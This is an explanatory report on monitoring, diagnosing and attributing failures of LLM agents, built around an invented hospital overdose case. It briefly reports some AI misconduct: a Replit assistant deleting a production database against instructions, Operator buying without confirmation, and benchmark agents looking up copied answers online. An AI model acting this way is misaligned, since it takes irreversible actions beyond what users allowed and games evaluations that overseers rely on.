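# Monitoring, diagnosing and attributing failures of autonomous AI systems in high-stakes use

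## What monitoring, diagnosis and attribution mean

Monitoring, diagnosis and attribution are three tasks in dealing with failures of AI systems that work on their own where mistakes have serious consequences, such as in hospitals, trading firms or vehicles. Monitoring means observing the system in use to notice that it is failing or about to fail. Diagnosis means inferring which defects could explain the symptoms. Attribution means identifying the part of the system that caused a particular failure and, where possible, the step at which it did so. Engineers did all of this for computers and machines long before language models existed. Most recent research concerns systems that run on large language models (LLMs), which can fail without any outward sign.

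### Agents and their traces

An agent is an AI system that takes a series of actions towards a goal. In this report, it is usually a language model with tools for tasks such as searching a database, running code, filling in a form or sending a message. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) describes an agent's operation as a loop in which it observes its surroundings, updates its internal state, acts, and then observes the result. This can go on for hundreds of steps. A misreading at an early step therefore becomes input to later ones, and the damage may show only at the end. A conventional program often stops with an error message where it breaks, whereas an agent can carry on and produce a wrong answer that looks right.

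In a multi-agent system, several agents with different roles pass work to one another. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) covers the simplest case, in which exactly one agent acts at each step. Working systems also contain parts that are not agents. *POIROT* (Dellibarda Varela, Sendra-Arranz and colleagues, 2026) defines a system as S = (A, C, H, U), where A is the set of agents, C the software components, H the hardware and U the human actors, and allows a failure to originate in any of these. An investigation can attribute a failure only to the parts it considers, so a method that considers only agents cannot identify a broken sensor as the cause.

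A trace, or log, is the ordered record of one run. Huo and colleagues call it a trajectory, in which each step contains the agent's reasoning, its response or proposed action, the action it took, and what the environment returned. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 90 studies, describes such records as semi-structured. The tracing software records which call led to which and which model answered in a fixed format, while the questions, retrieved documents and messages are mostly free text.

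### An invented example

In an invented case, a hospital uses three agents to prescribe a drug that the kidneys clear from the blood, so a patient with weak kidneys needs less of it. The record agent reads the patient's hospital record, the dosing agent calculates a dose, and the ordering agent writes the order. A laboratory feed supplies the kidney values. A pharmacist approves every order before it goes to the ward.

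On Thursday the feed delivers Monday's kidney value, but the patient's kidneys have got much worse since then. The dosing agent does not check the date on the value and calculates a dose that would have suited the patient on Monday. The ordering agent copies that dose correctly and the pharmacist approves it, so the system has ordered an overdose.

### Fault, error and failure

Dependability engineering, the field concerned with how far people can justifiably rely on computer systems, uses the word "error" more narrowly than everyday speech, in which almost anything in this story could be called one. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines a failure as an event in which the service a system delivers departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, and a fault is the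 "adjudged or hypothesized cause" of an error.

In the hospital, the failure is the overdose order. The error is the wrong information inside the system, first an outdated kidney value and then a wrong dose. The faults are whatever put that information there or let it through.

Many errors never become failures. Something may overwrite the wrong value, or the system may never need it. If the pharmacist had refused the order, there would have been an error but no failure of the whole system. A fault can also lie dormant, producing no error until some input activates it. The missing date check may have been there since the hospital installed the dosing agent, but it does no harm as long as the feed delivers fresh values.

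Components are themselves systems, so the definitions apply at each level, and one component's failure can become another's fault. The feed failed when it delivered Monday's value, and that failure was an external fault for the dosing agent, which receives service from the feed. Avižienis and colleagues hold that an external fault can do harm only if an internal fault, which they call a vulnerability, lets it in. The missing date check is a vulnerability. It is also an omission, the absence of an action where someone should have acted. With a language model, it isn't obvious whose omission it is. The developers may never have told the agent to check dates, or they may have told it and it didn't, and these two cases need different repairs.

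Searching for a single fault can mislead. Avižienis and colleagues observe that later examination often traces a system failure to several faults that existed together. The feed and the date check are an example, and the pharmacist's approval arguably belongs with them, because the hospital put the pharmacist there to stop an error from becoming a failure.

People can also disagree about whether a failure happened. Avižienis and colleagues judge failure by what the system is for, which a written specification may describe badly. Suppose the hospital's specification told the dosing agent to use whatever value the feed supplied. The agent followed the specification, but the patient still faces an overdose, and the specification contains a fault.

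### Three questions about one overdose

Monitoring means checking whether a system is failing. One form is real-time failure detection. The non-profit Partnership on AI, in *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* (2025), describes this as automated monitoring that tracks an agent's behaviour as it unfolds, flags anomalies, and either halts the run or passes it to a human. A slower form examines thousands of orders together to see whether doses are gradually rising.

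For the Thursday order, monitoring would have to raise an alarm before a nurse gives the drug. The alarm need not explain anything. A warning that the kidney value is three days old, or that the dose is unusually high for a patient in this condition, would be enough. The detector can also miss a failure or raise a false alarm. False alarms matter because a pharmacist who sees a warning on every other order will probably stop reading them.

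Diagnosis answers "what could be wrong?". It starts from a symptom, here a dose too high for this patient, and quite different faults produce that symptom:

- the feed delivered an old or incorrect kidney value;
- the record agent read the wrong weight, or another patient's record;
- the dosing agent had the right numbers and used the wrong formula;
- the ordering agent misplaced a decimal point.

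A useful diagnosis would give this list, preferably with the more likely candidates first, and identify the observations that distinguish between them. Two are easy to check here. The date on the kidney value shows that the feed supplied an outdated result, and comparing the calculated dose with the written one shows that the ordering agent didn't introduce the error. Neither rules out a wrong weight or a wrong formula, so someone would still have to redo the calculation from the patient's real data.

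Attribution means identifying what caused a particular failure, in this case one patient's wrong dose on one Thursday. A natural test is whether the run would have ended well if a given part had behaved correctly. With a fresh value from the feed, the dose would have been right. If the dosing agent had checked the date, it could have requested a new value. If the pharmacist had refused the order, it would not have been carried out. The feed, the dosing agent and the pharmacist all pass the test. The ordering agent did nothing that needs correcting, but a hasty reader of the trace might well blame it because its name is on the order. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns against blaming whichever worker touched the failure last, or first, since the repair then goes to a component that behaved correctly given its inputs.

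When several parts pass the test, researchers differ on which to identify. Zhang and colleagues choose the agent that made the earliest mistake whose correction would have prevented the failure. In the hospital case that is the dosing agent, because their method can select only agents and the feed is not one. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues mark every component as faulty or not, so they could identify the feed, the dosing agent and the pharmacist. A single name may be enough for someone who wants to know which agent to repair, but a hospital that wants to prevent more overdoses should probably ask for the whole set.

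The literature does not use these terms consistently. Wang and colleagues separate anomaly detection, which determines whether abnormal behaviour is present, from failure diagnosis, which starts from an observed failure and includes attribution. *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026) uses "attribution" for classifying the kind of failure and treats locating the failure as a separate task. Two papers that report "attribution accuracy" may therefore have measured different things.

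### Cause, blame and liability

Attribution in this sense is a claim about causes. Researchers often describe it in terms of responsibility (Zhang and colleagues use the term "failure-responsible agent"), which makes it easy to infer blame, even though that inference needs further premises.

*Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), a study of how mock jurors distribute fault when generative AI does harm, draws on the Path Model of Blame, a psychological account by Malle and colleagues. In this model, people consider causality and intention. Where nobody intended the outcome, blame depends on whether a person had an obligation to prevent it and the capacity to do so. The pharmacist had the obligation, but whether they had the capacity depends on facts that the causal test does not cover, such as whether the screen showed the date of the kidney value or how many orders were waiting.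 The study also uses Elish's term "moral crumple zone" for the excessive responsibility that people place on the human operator nearest to the accident, who in the hospital case is the pharmacist.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the law*, legal responsibility very often depends on showing that a specific action, event or state of affairs caused a specific harm. Showing this is seldom enough to establish liability. *Toward a Unified Security Framework for AI Agents* (2025) sets out two models, each with a condition about control and a condition about knowledge. Under the intention and culpability model, a party must have made a free and voluntary choice and actually known the facts. Under the risk and negligence model, the party must have caused the damage, and the consequences must have been reasonably foreseeable. It is hard to see how a dosing agent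 could meet the conditions of the intention model. The company that supplied it might well meet those of the negligence model, if anyone could have foreseen that laboratory feeds sometimes deliver old values.

The European Union's new product liability rules show the same gap. They cover software, including AI systems, and Latham & Watkins' *New EU Product Liability Directive Comes Into Force* (2024) gives 9 December 2026 as the latest date for their enforcement. According to a European Parliament summary, a claimant must prove that the product was defective, that there was damage, and that the defect caused the damage. A flawless attribution to the dosing agent would help prove the causal link but would leave open whether a dosing agent without a date check counts as a defective product. Avižienis and colleagues likewise leave the question of professional malpractice to a board of inquiry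 or a court.

### What makes a setting high-stakes

Partnership on AI says the strength of failure detection should depend on three factors: stakes, reversibility and affordances. Stakes are how serious the consequences would be if the agent failed. The organisation rates stakes as high for work that affects someone's health or safety, access to sensitive personal data and tasks in regulated high-risk fields, and as low for scheduling and summarising. Reversibility is how easily someone can correct or undo an action. Money transfers, deleted records and sent messages count as irreversible, while actions in a test environment count as reversible. Affordances are what the agent's design enables it to do. An agent that selects and chains its own tools, plans at length and remembers earlier sessions has wide affordances, and its failures are more likely to be subtle or to cascade. An agent with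 a fixed workflow and no memory beyond the current episode has narrow affordances.

The factors can vary independently. The hospital system has very high stakes but rather narrow affordances, since each agent does one job in a fixed sequence. Its reversibility changes by the hour, because anyone with the authority can cancel the drug order, but only until a nurse gives the drug. The value of an alarm may therefore depend heavily on when it is raised.

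AI systems can also take irreversible actions outside medicine. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) report in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* that an AI assistant from the software company Replit deleted a production database despite instructions not to, and that OpenAI's agent Operator made a purchase without the user's confirmation. Partnership on AI lists both deletion and payment as actions that are hard to reverse.

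### Attribution from outside and from inside

Someone or something has to produce the attribution, and it can come from either of two places.

It can come from outside the system. The hospital's safety officer, who took no part in Thursday's events, reads the whole trace and reaches a finding. A language model can do the same job. A single evaluator is one model that reads the whole trace and names the culprit.

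It can also come from components inside the system. The feed might mark its own value as out of date, or the agents that did the work might report, after the overdose, where they think the fault lay. In the protocol of Dellibarda Varela and colleagues, each agent casts a private vote over a list of all the components, including human participants. Only the record, dosing and ordering agents would vote, but they could accuse the feed or the pharmacist.

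Dellibarda Varela and colleagues point out that an outside evaluator has to master the domain and take in the entire history of the run at once, while each agent already has the context of its own part. But one of the three voters in the hospital is the agent that failed to check the date.

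## Why good test results do not establish reliability

Developers usually test an agent on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with known correct outcomes, and report its accuracy, the share of tasks it gets right. Suppose the hospital in the invented example had tried its three agents on 300 past prescriptions and found every dose correct. That would be decent evidence that the agents can work out doses, but it would not have revealed the risk of Thursday's failure, because the laboratory feed supplied a fresh kidney value in all 300 cases. Even if some cases had lacked a fresh value, 300 runs would be too few to rule out a rare failure. If some doses had been wrong, the accuracy figure alone would not have shown whether the agents fail on a few recognisable patients or at random.

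### Four dimensions of reliability

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University drew four dimensions of reliability from how aviation, nuclear power, carmaking and similar industries treat it. Consistency is whether an agent behaves the same way when it repeats a task under the same conditions. Robustness is whether it keeps working when a tool times out, a data format changes or a user words the request differently. Predictability is whether its stated confidence matches how often it succeeds and distinguishes its successes from its failures. Safety, which they deliberately define narrowly, is how much harm the agent's failures do. They designed twelve metrics to measure these dimensions separately from accuracy.

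Outcome consistency is the easiest to follow. The tester runs each task several times and records p, the share of runs that succeed. The agent's score is the mean over all tasks of

(2p − 1)²

A task scores 1 if the agent always solves it or never solves it, and 0 if the agent solves it half the time. Two agents can therefore have the same 80% accuracy on ten tasks but different scores. If the first agent solves every task 80% of the time, each task scores (2 × 0.8 − 1)² = 0.36, and so does the agent. If the second always solves eight of the tasks and never solves the other two, it scores 1. The second agent's owner can find the two tasks it fails and send them to a person, but the first agent's owner can't do this, because any run may fail.

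A high consistency score therefore does not show that an agent performs well, since an agent can fail consistently. In Princeton's *Benchmark*, a page of scores for the GAIA benchmark, the least accurate of 15 agents solves only 12.9% of the tasks but has an outcome consistency of 0.84, level with the best.

The formula for outcome consistency has changed, so older and newer published scores are not directly comparable. *New Paper*, which announced an earlier version of the work, gave scores of 30% to 75%. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the site where the group posts current results, explains that the old formula overstated the spread between runs. It gave every task with mixed results a score below zero, which the software then set to zero. An agent that succeeded in four out of five runs of a task used to score 0 on that task and now scores 0.36. With the corrected formula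 and a newer set of models, scores range from 0.55 to 0.87, averaged over two benchmarks.

The corrected formula describes the runs that took place, as the group intended. With only five runs per task, it still gives an erratic agent a somewhat inflated score. Five tosses of a fair coin cannot split evenly, and sometimes all land the same way, so an agent with a true 50% chance of success on every task would score 0.2 on average.

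Two other metrics compare the agent's actions across runs, one by the kinds of action it takes and the other by their order, and a third measures how much its costs vary. Robustness is accuracy under disturbed conditions divided by accuracy under normal ones. Predictability includes calibration and discrimination. An agent is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches its success rate. An agent that states 80% confidence on every task and solves 80% of them is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is useless for picking out the failures. Discrimination measures how often the agent is more confident about a randomly chosen success than about a randomly chosen failure, so a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

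The Princeton group calculates an agent's safety score by multiplying the share of tasks in which the agent breaks a rule by the average severity of those violations, then subtracting the product from 1. It leaves this score out of the overall reliability score because an average can hide a rare catastrophe. The safety score can also hide how often an agent breaks rules. The group's *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* gives OpenAI's GPT-5.5 a safety score of 0.962 for simulated airline customer service, although the model broke a rule in 6.4% of tasks, with an average severity of 0.6 on a scale where 1 is the worst. An airline would probably want to see the violation rate before the safety score.

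### What the tests of 15 models found

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on two benchmarks. The first was GAIA's validation set, which has 165 questions that require web browsing, running code or reading files, each with one short correct answer. In the second, τ-bench, the agent talks to a simulated airline customer and changes bookings in a database, and it succeeds if the database ends up in the right state. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks because other researchers had found errors in the other 24.

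Each agent did every task five times. Where the model allowed it, the testers set its temperature, which controls random variation in its wording, to zero. Results still varied, because rounding and server load can change a model's output. The testers also had another model, GPT-4o, reword each task five times with typing errors and abbreviations. They changed the format of data and tools, and injected faults such as timeouts and server errors into 20% of calls. After each task, they asked the agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 100.

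Accuracy rose steadily over the 24 months of model releases, while overall reliability rose only a little, with moderate gains on τ-bench and almost none on GAIA. Princeton's *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* reports 60.3% accuracy and 0.795 outcome consistency for that OpenAI model. For OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released four months later, Princeton reports 79.5% accuracy, about 19 points higher, and 0.829 outcome consistency, only about 0.03 higher.

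A model can also be much more consistent on one kind of work than on another. According to Princeton's *Agent*, GPT-5.5 scores 0.84 for overall consistency on τ-bench and 0.61 on GAIA. Its outcome consistency on GAIA is 0.60. With five runs, a task with mixed results scores either 0.36 or 0.04, so a mean of 0.60 implies that the model both succeeded and failed on between 42% and 63% of the GAIA tasks, which a single run of the benchmark could not have shown.

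For comparing accuracy with reliability, the separate metrics are better evidence than the overall reliability score, which averages consistency, predictability and robustness. Most models already score above 0.9 for robustness, so a third of the overall score has little room to rise. On GAIA, one agent with 25.7% accuracy has an overall reliability of 0.82. Princeton's *Provider* gives Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro the same 0.82 with 76.2% accuracy.

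Among those, outcome consistency stayed low for all models. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because a larger model has more ways of solving a task and does not always pick the same one. The agents tended to take similar kinds of action from run to run, but in a different order.

Calibration improved clearly in the newer models, and Anthropic's models did best. Discrimination, which measures how well an agent's confidence separates its successes from its failures, improved on τ-bench, where GPT-5.5 scores 0.720 against 0.567 for GPT-5.2. On GAIA it stagnated or got worse. Gemini 3.5 Flash has the highest GAIA accuracy of the 15 agents, 79.2%, but the lowest discrimination, 0.57. A monitor that relied on its stated confidence would be close to guessing which tasks it had failed.

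Most agents handled faults and changed formats well, yet some lost a good deal of accuracy when the same request was worded differently. Rabanser and colleagues find this counterintuitive, but it may be partly because the faults were mild. In their published pseudocode, the software that injects a fault also retries the call up to three times, with a 30%, then 50%, then 70% chance of success. Only about one in ten injected faults persists through all three retries, so the agent encounters a lasting fault in roughly 2% of its calls. The researchers caution that their tests cover only some of the disturbances agents encounter in use.

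They list other limitations. The two benchmarks cover only a small part of the work agents do. Each benchmark used one scaffold, the software that connects a model to its tools, and a different one might produce a different profile. A language model judged the safety violations and may have misjudged some. The choice and weighting of the metrics are partly subjective, and a temperature of zero may make agents look steadier than they would be at the settings that give the best accuracy. The tracker also covers models only up to May 2026, and the group had not yet tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8.

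### Would a more capable model make this redundant?

Rabanser and colleagues accept that perfect accuracy would solve these problems, since a model that is always right is also perfectly consistent and can state 100% confidence every time without being wrong. They argue that this has little practical relevance when accuracy is less than perfect. Today's agents are well short of perfect on realistic tasks, and the researchers expect that to continue because benchmarks get harder as models improve. Until agents are perfect, two models with equal accuracy can still differ in the same way as the two agents with ten tasks.

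The formula implies that an agent with accuracy a has an outcome consistency of at least (2a − 1)², which is the score when failures are spread evenly over all tasks. At 80% accuracy this minimum is 0.36, so accuracy leaves consistency largely undetermined. At 99% it is 0.96, so the objectors are right, on this one metric, that a very accurate agent must be consistent.

High accuracy is much weaker evidence of the other dimensions of reliability. The accuracy of an agent that scores 99% on the benchmark may still drop sharply when users phrase things differently, and its failures on the remaining 1% may be misfiled documents or deleted databases. Rabanser and colleagues point out that the acceptable level of reliability depends on who checks the work. An agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest can be a useful assistant to someone who reviews its output, but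 an unacceptable replacement for that person.

They concede that more consistency isn't always better, since a brainstorming tool shouldn't return the same ideas every time, but this concern seems minor for drug orders.

So suppose that the agents do become very accurate, and failures become rare. The difficulty then is to find out how rare.

### How much a clean test record proves

Let q be the unknown chance that a run fails. If the runs are independent and come from the same mix of cases as real use, the chance of n runs in a row without a failure is (1 − q)ⁿ. A tester who sees a clean record can exclude, at the usual 95% level, every value of q that would have made such a record less than 5% likely. The boundary lies where (1 − q)ⁿ = 0.05. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small q the logarithm of 1 − q is about −q, so the boundary is close to

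q = 3/n

For the hospital's 300 error-free prescriptions, this gives 1%. The true failure rate may be far lower, but the test supports only the claim that it is below about 1%. If the hospital writes 200 such orders a day, a rate just under 1% would mean nearly two wrong orders every day.

| Independent runs without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 26 (every checked τ-bench task once) | 10.9% |
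| 165 (every GAIA task in the study once) | 1.8% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 300,000 | 0.001% |

A single failure in 300 runs raises the upper bound on the failure rate to about 1.6%, and the hospital would need about 470 runs in total, with no second failure, to bring it back below 1%.

The bound also assumes that the runs are independent. Running the 26 airline tasks five times each gives 130 runs, but it doesn't give the bound for 130 independent runs. The repeats measure consistency, and if the agent can always do those 26 tasks, they add little evidence about how it would handle a new one. The same problem arises with 300 prescriptions from one ward with similar patients. Narrowing the bound on failures in use requires new cases from the relevant population.

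### Very low failure rates

Some industries require failure rates far below any in the table. Rabanser and colleagues report that aviation certification aims for fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. By the rule above, demonstrating this by testing alone would take three billion hours without such a failure. That is about 340,000 years for one test system, or 340 years for a thousand systems running in parallel.

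Butler and Finelli made this argument in 1993 in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They also considered a common workaround, in which separate teams write versions of the same program and the system uses the majority output. If the versions failed independently, combining three mediocre programs would produce an excellent system. But programmers may make the same mistakes in the same hard parts of the problem, and ruling this out at the level required would take tests about as long as the ones the workaround was meant to avoid.

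Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion in the same year, in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, with a different calculation. If a tester starts with no opinion about the failure rate and watches a system run for t hours without a failure, the chance that it survives another s hours is t/(t + s). After 10,000 hours without a failure, the system has a 99.9% chance of surviving the next ten hours, but only a 50% chance of surviving the next 10,000. A tester who starts with a more favourable opinion can end with a stronger claim, but most of that claim then comes from the opinion.

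The target for vehicles is less demanding, but an ordinary test programme still cannot show that it has been met. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) used the death rate on American roads, about 1.09 per 100 million miles, as its benchmark. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars do no worse, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a fatal crash. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

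How far this applies to language-model agents depends on what they do. An agent that works with text can run thousands of simulated cases in parallel, so 300,000 runs are possible where 275 million road miles aren't. The main constraint is then the quality of the cases rather than the number of runs, because someone still has to know the right outcome of each case. The errors in almost half of the original 50 airline tasks suggest that this is hard even on a small scale. For drug orders, a claim of "fewer than one wrong dose in 100,000" looks testable in principle if the hospital can produce enough realistic cases with trustworthy answers.

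### Errors over many steps

Test scores can also mislead when they measure single steps but the work takes many. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time, the steps are independent, and a run succeeds only when every step is right, its chance of completing 100 steps correctly is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. The chance falls below one half at step 69. To complete 100 steps correctly 99% of the time, the agent can err only about once in 10,000 steps, and supporting that rate by testing takes about 30,000 steps without an error.

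This common calculation is often wrong in its details, because steps are rarely independent and a wrong step does not always ruin the run. An agent can read an error message and try again, and in the hospital, the pharmacist can refuse a bad order. If the agent corrects nine out of ten of its errors, the rate of damaging errors falls from 1% to 0.1% per step, and the chance of a good run rises from 37% to 90%.

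Errors may also cluster. Suppose that each run has 100 steps, and that half of the tasks are easy, with no errors, and half are hard, with 2% errors per step. The average success rate is still 99% per step, but about 57% of runs finish correctly because all the errors occur in the hard tasks. In the extreme case, one run in a hundred goes wrong at every step and the rest have no errors, so 99% of runs succeed. For a given average error rate per step, this kind of clustering increases the share of runs that finish correctly.

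An error rate measured on short tasks can also be too low for long ones, if an early misreading makes later steps harder or if the agent gets worse as its record of the run grows. Rabanser and colleagues recall the launch of Microsoft's Bing Chat in 2023, when the chatbot held on to false claims and became argumentative or hostile over long conversations. Microsoft limited the length of conversations. A test made up of short exchanges would have missed most of this behavior.

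Redundant components provide less protection when their failures are dependent. Suppose the hospital adds two checking agents that each miss 10% of wrong doses. If they miss doses independently, both will miss only 1%. If they run on the same model and tend to miss the same doses, both may miss close to 10%, and the second checker adds almost nothing. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) cites experiments in which agents built on the same model showed a strong tendency to fail together, and concludes that multiplying component reliabilities is invalid in such cases. It also cites a finding that, in some hierarchies of agents, longer chains of delegation led to more unauthorised actions even while the agents completed more of their tasks, so a tester who counted only completed tasks would have recorded an improvement.

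So neither 37% nor 99% follows from the per-step figure. Measuring how often whole runs succeed requires testing whole runs, at the same length and with the same checks as in actual use.

### When the test stops resembling the use

Every calculation so far depends on the test cases coming from the same population as the real ones. In classical reliability engineering, reliability is the probability that a system works without failure for a stated period under stated conditions. Estimating it requires a definition of failure, the expected frequency of each kind of demand, and limits on the operating conditions. Rabanser and colleagues argue that for language-model agents all of these are currently ill-defined. People can disagree about whether an agent has failed if it reaches the right result by a forbidden route. An agent may also encounter web pages, tools and instructions that nobody listed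 at design time, so there is no fixed mix of demands to sample from. The software, data and users around it also keep changing. The group therefore presents its metrics as a working measure and does not claim to estimate a failure rate in the classical sense.

The hospital's 300 correct doses support a failure rate below about 1%, but only for patients whose kidney values are current. If the feed delivers an old value for one order in 50, the test provides no evidence of how the agents handle those orders. They might get every one wrong, which would make the overall failure rate at least 2%, twice the bound, even though the bound was calculated correctly.

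An agent may also have help during a benchmark that it won't have in use. When the Princeton researchers audited their own GAIA set-up, they found three ways for an agent to reach the answers, all of which they have since closed. The agent could open a folder containing a file with the correct answer. Folder names revealed which benchmark it was working on. And because many tasks require web browsing, agents could visit sites that host copies of the answers, which the researchers found they did in many cases. A score obtained in this way would be little evidence of how well an agent would do clinical work, where it couldn't look up the answers.

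Errors in the benchmark can instead make an agent look less reliable than it is. If the answer key is wrong, an agent that confidently gives the right answer will seem less able and more overconfident. In Princeton's tests, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 52.8% accuracy on the original airline tasks and 71.8% on the 26 checked ones, and its predictability score rose from 0.56 to 0.78. Some of the difference may be because the checked tasks are easier.

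The system also changes. Pan and colleagues treat a reliability claim as valid only for a stated definition of failure, stated operating conditions and documented evidence, and only while those conditions stay materially the same. In their example, a maintenance assistant retrieves an outdated procedure. The language model presents it as current, a technician accepts it, and the wrong action follows, although no single component seems to have failed. The same assistant could have passed every test with the same document before somebody replaced the procedure.

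### Why one approval is not enough

Test results therefore become outdated, but not on a predictable date. Pan and colleagues want developers to document each change to a prompt, model, tool, policy or workflow and to retest whatever it affects. They apply this to systems that learn from their own experience too, counting each change the system keeps as a new version. Rabanser and colleagues recommend repeating the tests at regular intervals even if the developer has changed nothing, because the agent's environment changes.

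Strictly, the 3/n rule starts again at n = 0 for each new model version. If the supplier of the dosing agent updates its model every month, the hospital needs 300 new clean runs a month to keep claiming a failure rate below about 1%, and 300,000 to keep claiming one below 1 in 100,000. In practice people carry over some confidence from the previous version, which is probably reasonable for a small change. But that depends on a judgement about how similar the versions are, which can't be made from the old test results alone. Rewording a prompt looks like a small change, yet some of the 15 models lost much of their accuracy when only the wording of a task changed.

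A single certificate before deployment can therefore cover only one configuration under the conditions of its test. Rabanser and colleagues still think an organisation could require minimum scores for consistency and safety before an agent leaves its trial phase, much as an aircraft must meet requirements before it enters service. But they warn that someone could use good reliability scores to justify deploying an agent too early, and they want human oversight, trials in a closed environment and monitoring alongside the tests.

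There is no settled way to organise approval after that. Thirty experts from universities, industry and government discussed this and other problems at a workshop in Valencia in March 2026. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues, 2026), which reports on the workshop, leaves open when a one-time certificate is enough and when a system needs continuous assurance. It calls for rules on who watches for drift after deployment, who may suspend or revoke an approval, and what evidence justifies granting it again. In the hospital, someone would need the authority to suspend or revoke the approval before the next update arrives, and would need records from real use to base the decision on.

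## What a system must record about its own operation

To find out what went wrong on Thursday, the hospital depends on the records its system made at the time. Asking the agents afterwards won't fill gaps in those records. If someone asks a language model on Friday why it chose Thursday's dose, it will produce an explanation based only on the text it is given, and that explanation may be wrong.

### What each missing record hides

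Each kind of record settles a different question about the overdose.

| Missing record | Question the hospital can't answer |
|---|---|
| Input to each agent | Did the dosing agent receive the date of the kidney value and overlook it, or did no date reach it? |
| Messages between agents | Did the record agent warn that the value was old? |
| Tool calls and results | Did the feed return the wrong value, or did an agent request the wrong one? |
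| Model and prompt versions | Did Thursday's prompt contain an instruction to check dates, or did someone add it on Friday? |
| Permissions | Could the dosing agent have requested a new blood test? |
| Times | Did the pharmacist approve the order before or after a newer kidney value arrived? |
| Actor behind each change | Did the ordering agent enter the dose, or did a person edit it later under the same login? |

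With each value it retrieves, the system must store both the time of retrieval and the date the underlying data was collected. The call to the feed ran on Thursday, so its timestamp looks normal. Only the date of the blood sample shows that the value was three days old.

An agent's permissions affect what needs to be fixed. If the dosing agent was not allowed to request a blood test, instructing it to request one in future will not help until someone changes its access.

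A record should also distinguish attempted actions from completed ones. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* describes an event stream with separate entries for sending a request, its effect outside the system, and saving the result. Suppose the ordering agent sends an order and crashes before saving the pharmacy's reply. In a plain transcript, it might look as if nothing happened, and a restarted agent could order the drug twice. Separate entries would show that the order went out and that its result is missing.

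### Spans and their parents

Several prescriptions may run at once, with their entries mixed together in the log. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that defines common formats for such records, deals with this by giving every operation an identifier. In OpenTelemetry's *Traces*, the record of one operation is a span. It has a name, a start and end time, its own identifier and that of its parent, the operation that contains it. All spans in one run share a trace identifier, and the first span has no parent. Thursday's run might look like this:

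```
prescription
├─ record agent
├─ dosing agent
│  ├─ tool call: get kidney value
│  └─ model call: calculate dose
└─ ordering agent
```

The tree shows that the dosing agent called the feed. If the pharmacist approves the order an hour later, after this trace has ended, the approval has its own trace, and a span link can connect it to the order.

A further set of conventions defines the field names for AI systems. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* covers the agent's name and version, the data source, the model requested and the model that produced the response. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* includes the name, arguments and result of each tool call. These names may still change. The project moved the conventions to a separate repository in June 2026 and had published no official release of them by 21 August,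 according to Wang's *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (2026), a post from the software vendor TrueFoundry.

A hospital that adopted the conventions with their default settings would still learn little about the overdose. By default, the software doesn't record instructions, inputs or outputs, because they are often large and sensitive. Recording tool arguments and results is also optional. The trace would show that the dosing agent called the feed and how long the call took, but it would omit the kidney value. It would also contain no sign of trouble, because every operation on Thursday finished normally, and OpenTelemetry leaves a span's status as "Unset" when it ends without a technical error. As of April 2026, the conventions' agent and tool spans also had no dedicated field for permissions or for the person who approved an action, so the hospital would have to add its own.

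### From an output back to its sources

A parent identifier shows which operation contained another, but it doesn't show where a number came from. In the tree above, the tool call and the model call share a parent, but the tree doesn't show that the model call used the tool call's result. Provenance records show this by linking each output to the data and operations that produced it.

The World Wide Web Consortium's 2013 PROV standard provides a general vocabulary for this. It distinguishes entities, such as a laboratory value, from activities, such as a calculation, and from the people or software responsible for them. For Thursday's order, the record would link the dose to the calculation that generated it, the calculation to the kidney value it used, and that value to its source, Monday's blood sample. An investigator can follow these links back from the overdose. The hospital can also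 follow them forward from the feed's outdated values to find every other dose that depended on one.

The data source identifier in the OpenTelemetry conventions is too coarse for this because it identifies the whole feed. The hospital would need an identifier for each laboratory value.

When a system uses a language model, it can record everything in the model's input, but that record doesn't show which parts the model relied on. If the input contained both Monday's and Thursday's kidney values, the provenance record would list both as sources of the dose. Someone would have to redo the calculation with each value to see which one produces that dose.

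### Records that reveal later changes

Anyone with write access to a log can change it, including a supplier worried about liability or an agent that can edit its own files. A hash chain makes such changes detectable. A hash function turns a text of any length into a short code, and with a good function nobody can feasibly find a second text with the same code. Each entry's code also covers the code of the entry before it:

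h₁ = H(entry 1), h₂ = H(h₁, entry 2), h₃ = H(h₂, entry 3)

Suppose someone later changes "Monday" to "Thursday" in the first entry. The codes below are invented and much shorter than real ones.

| Entry | Original code | Code after the change |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Feed delivers kidney value from Monday | 7c1e | 19d3 |
| 2. Dosing agent calculates the dose | 4b90 | a6f2 |
| 3. Pharmacist approves the order | e2a5 | 08bc |

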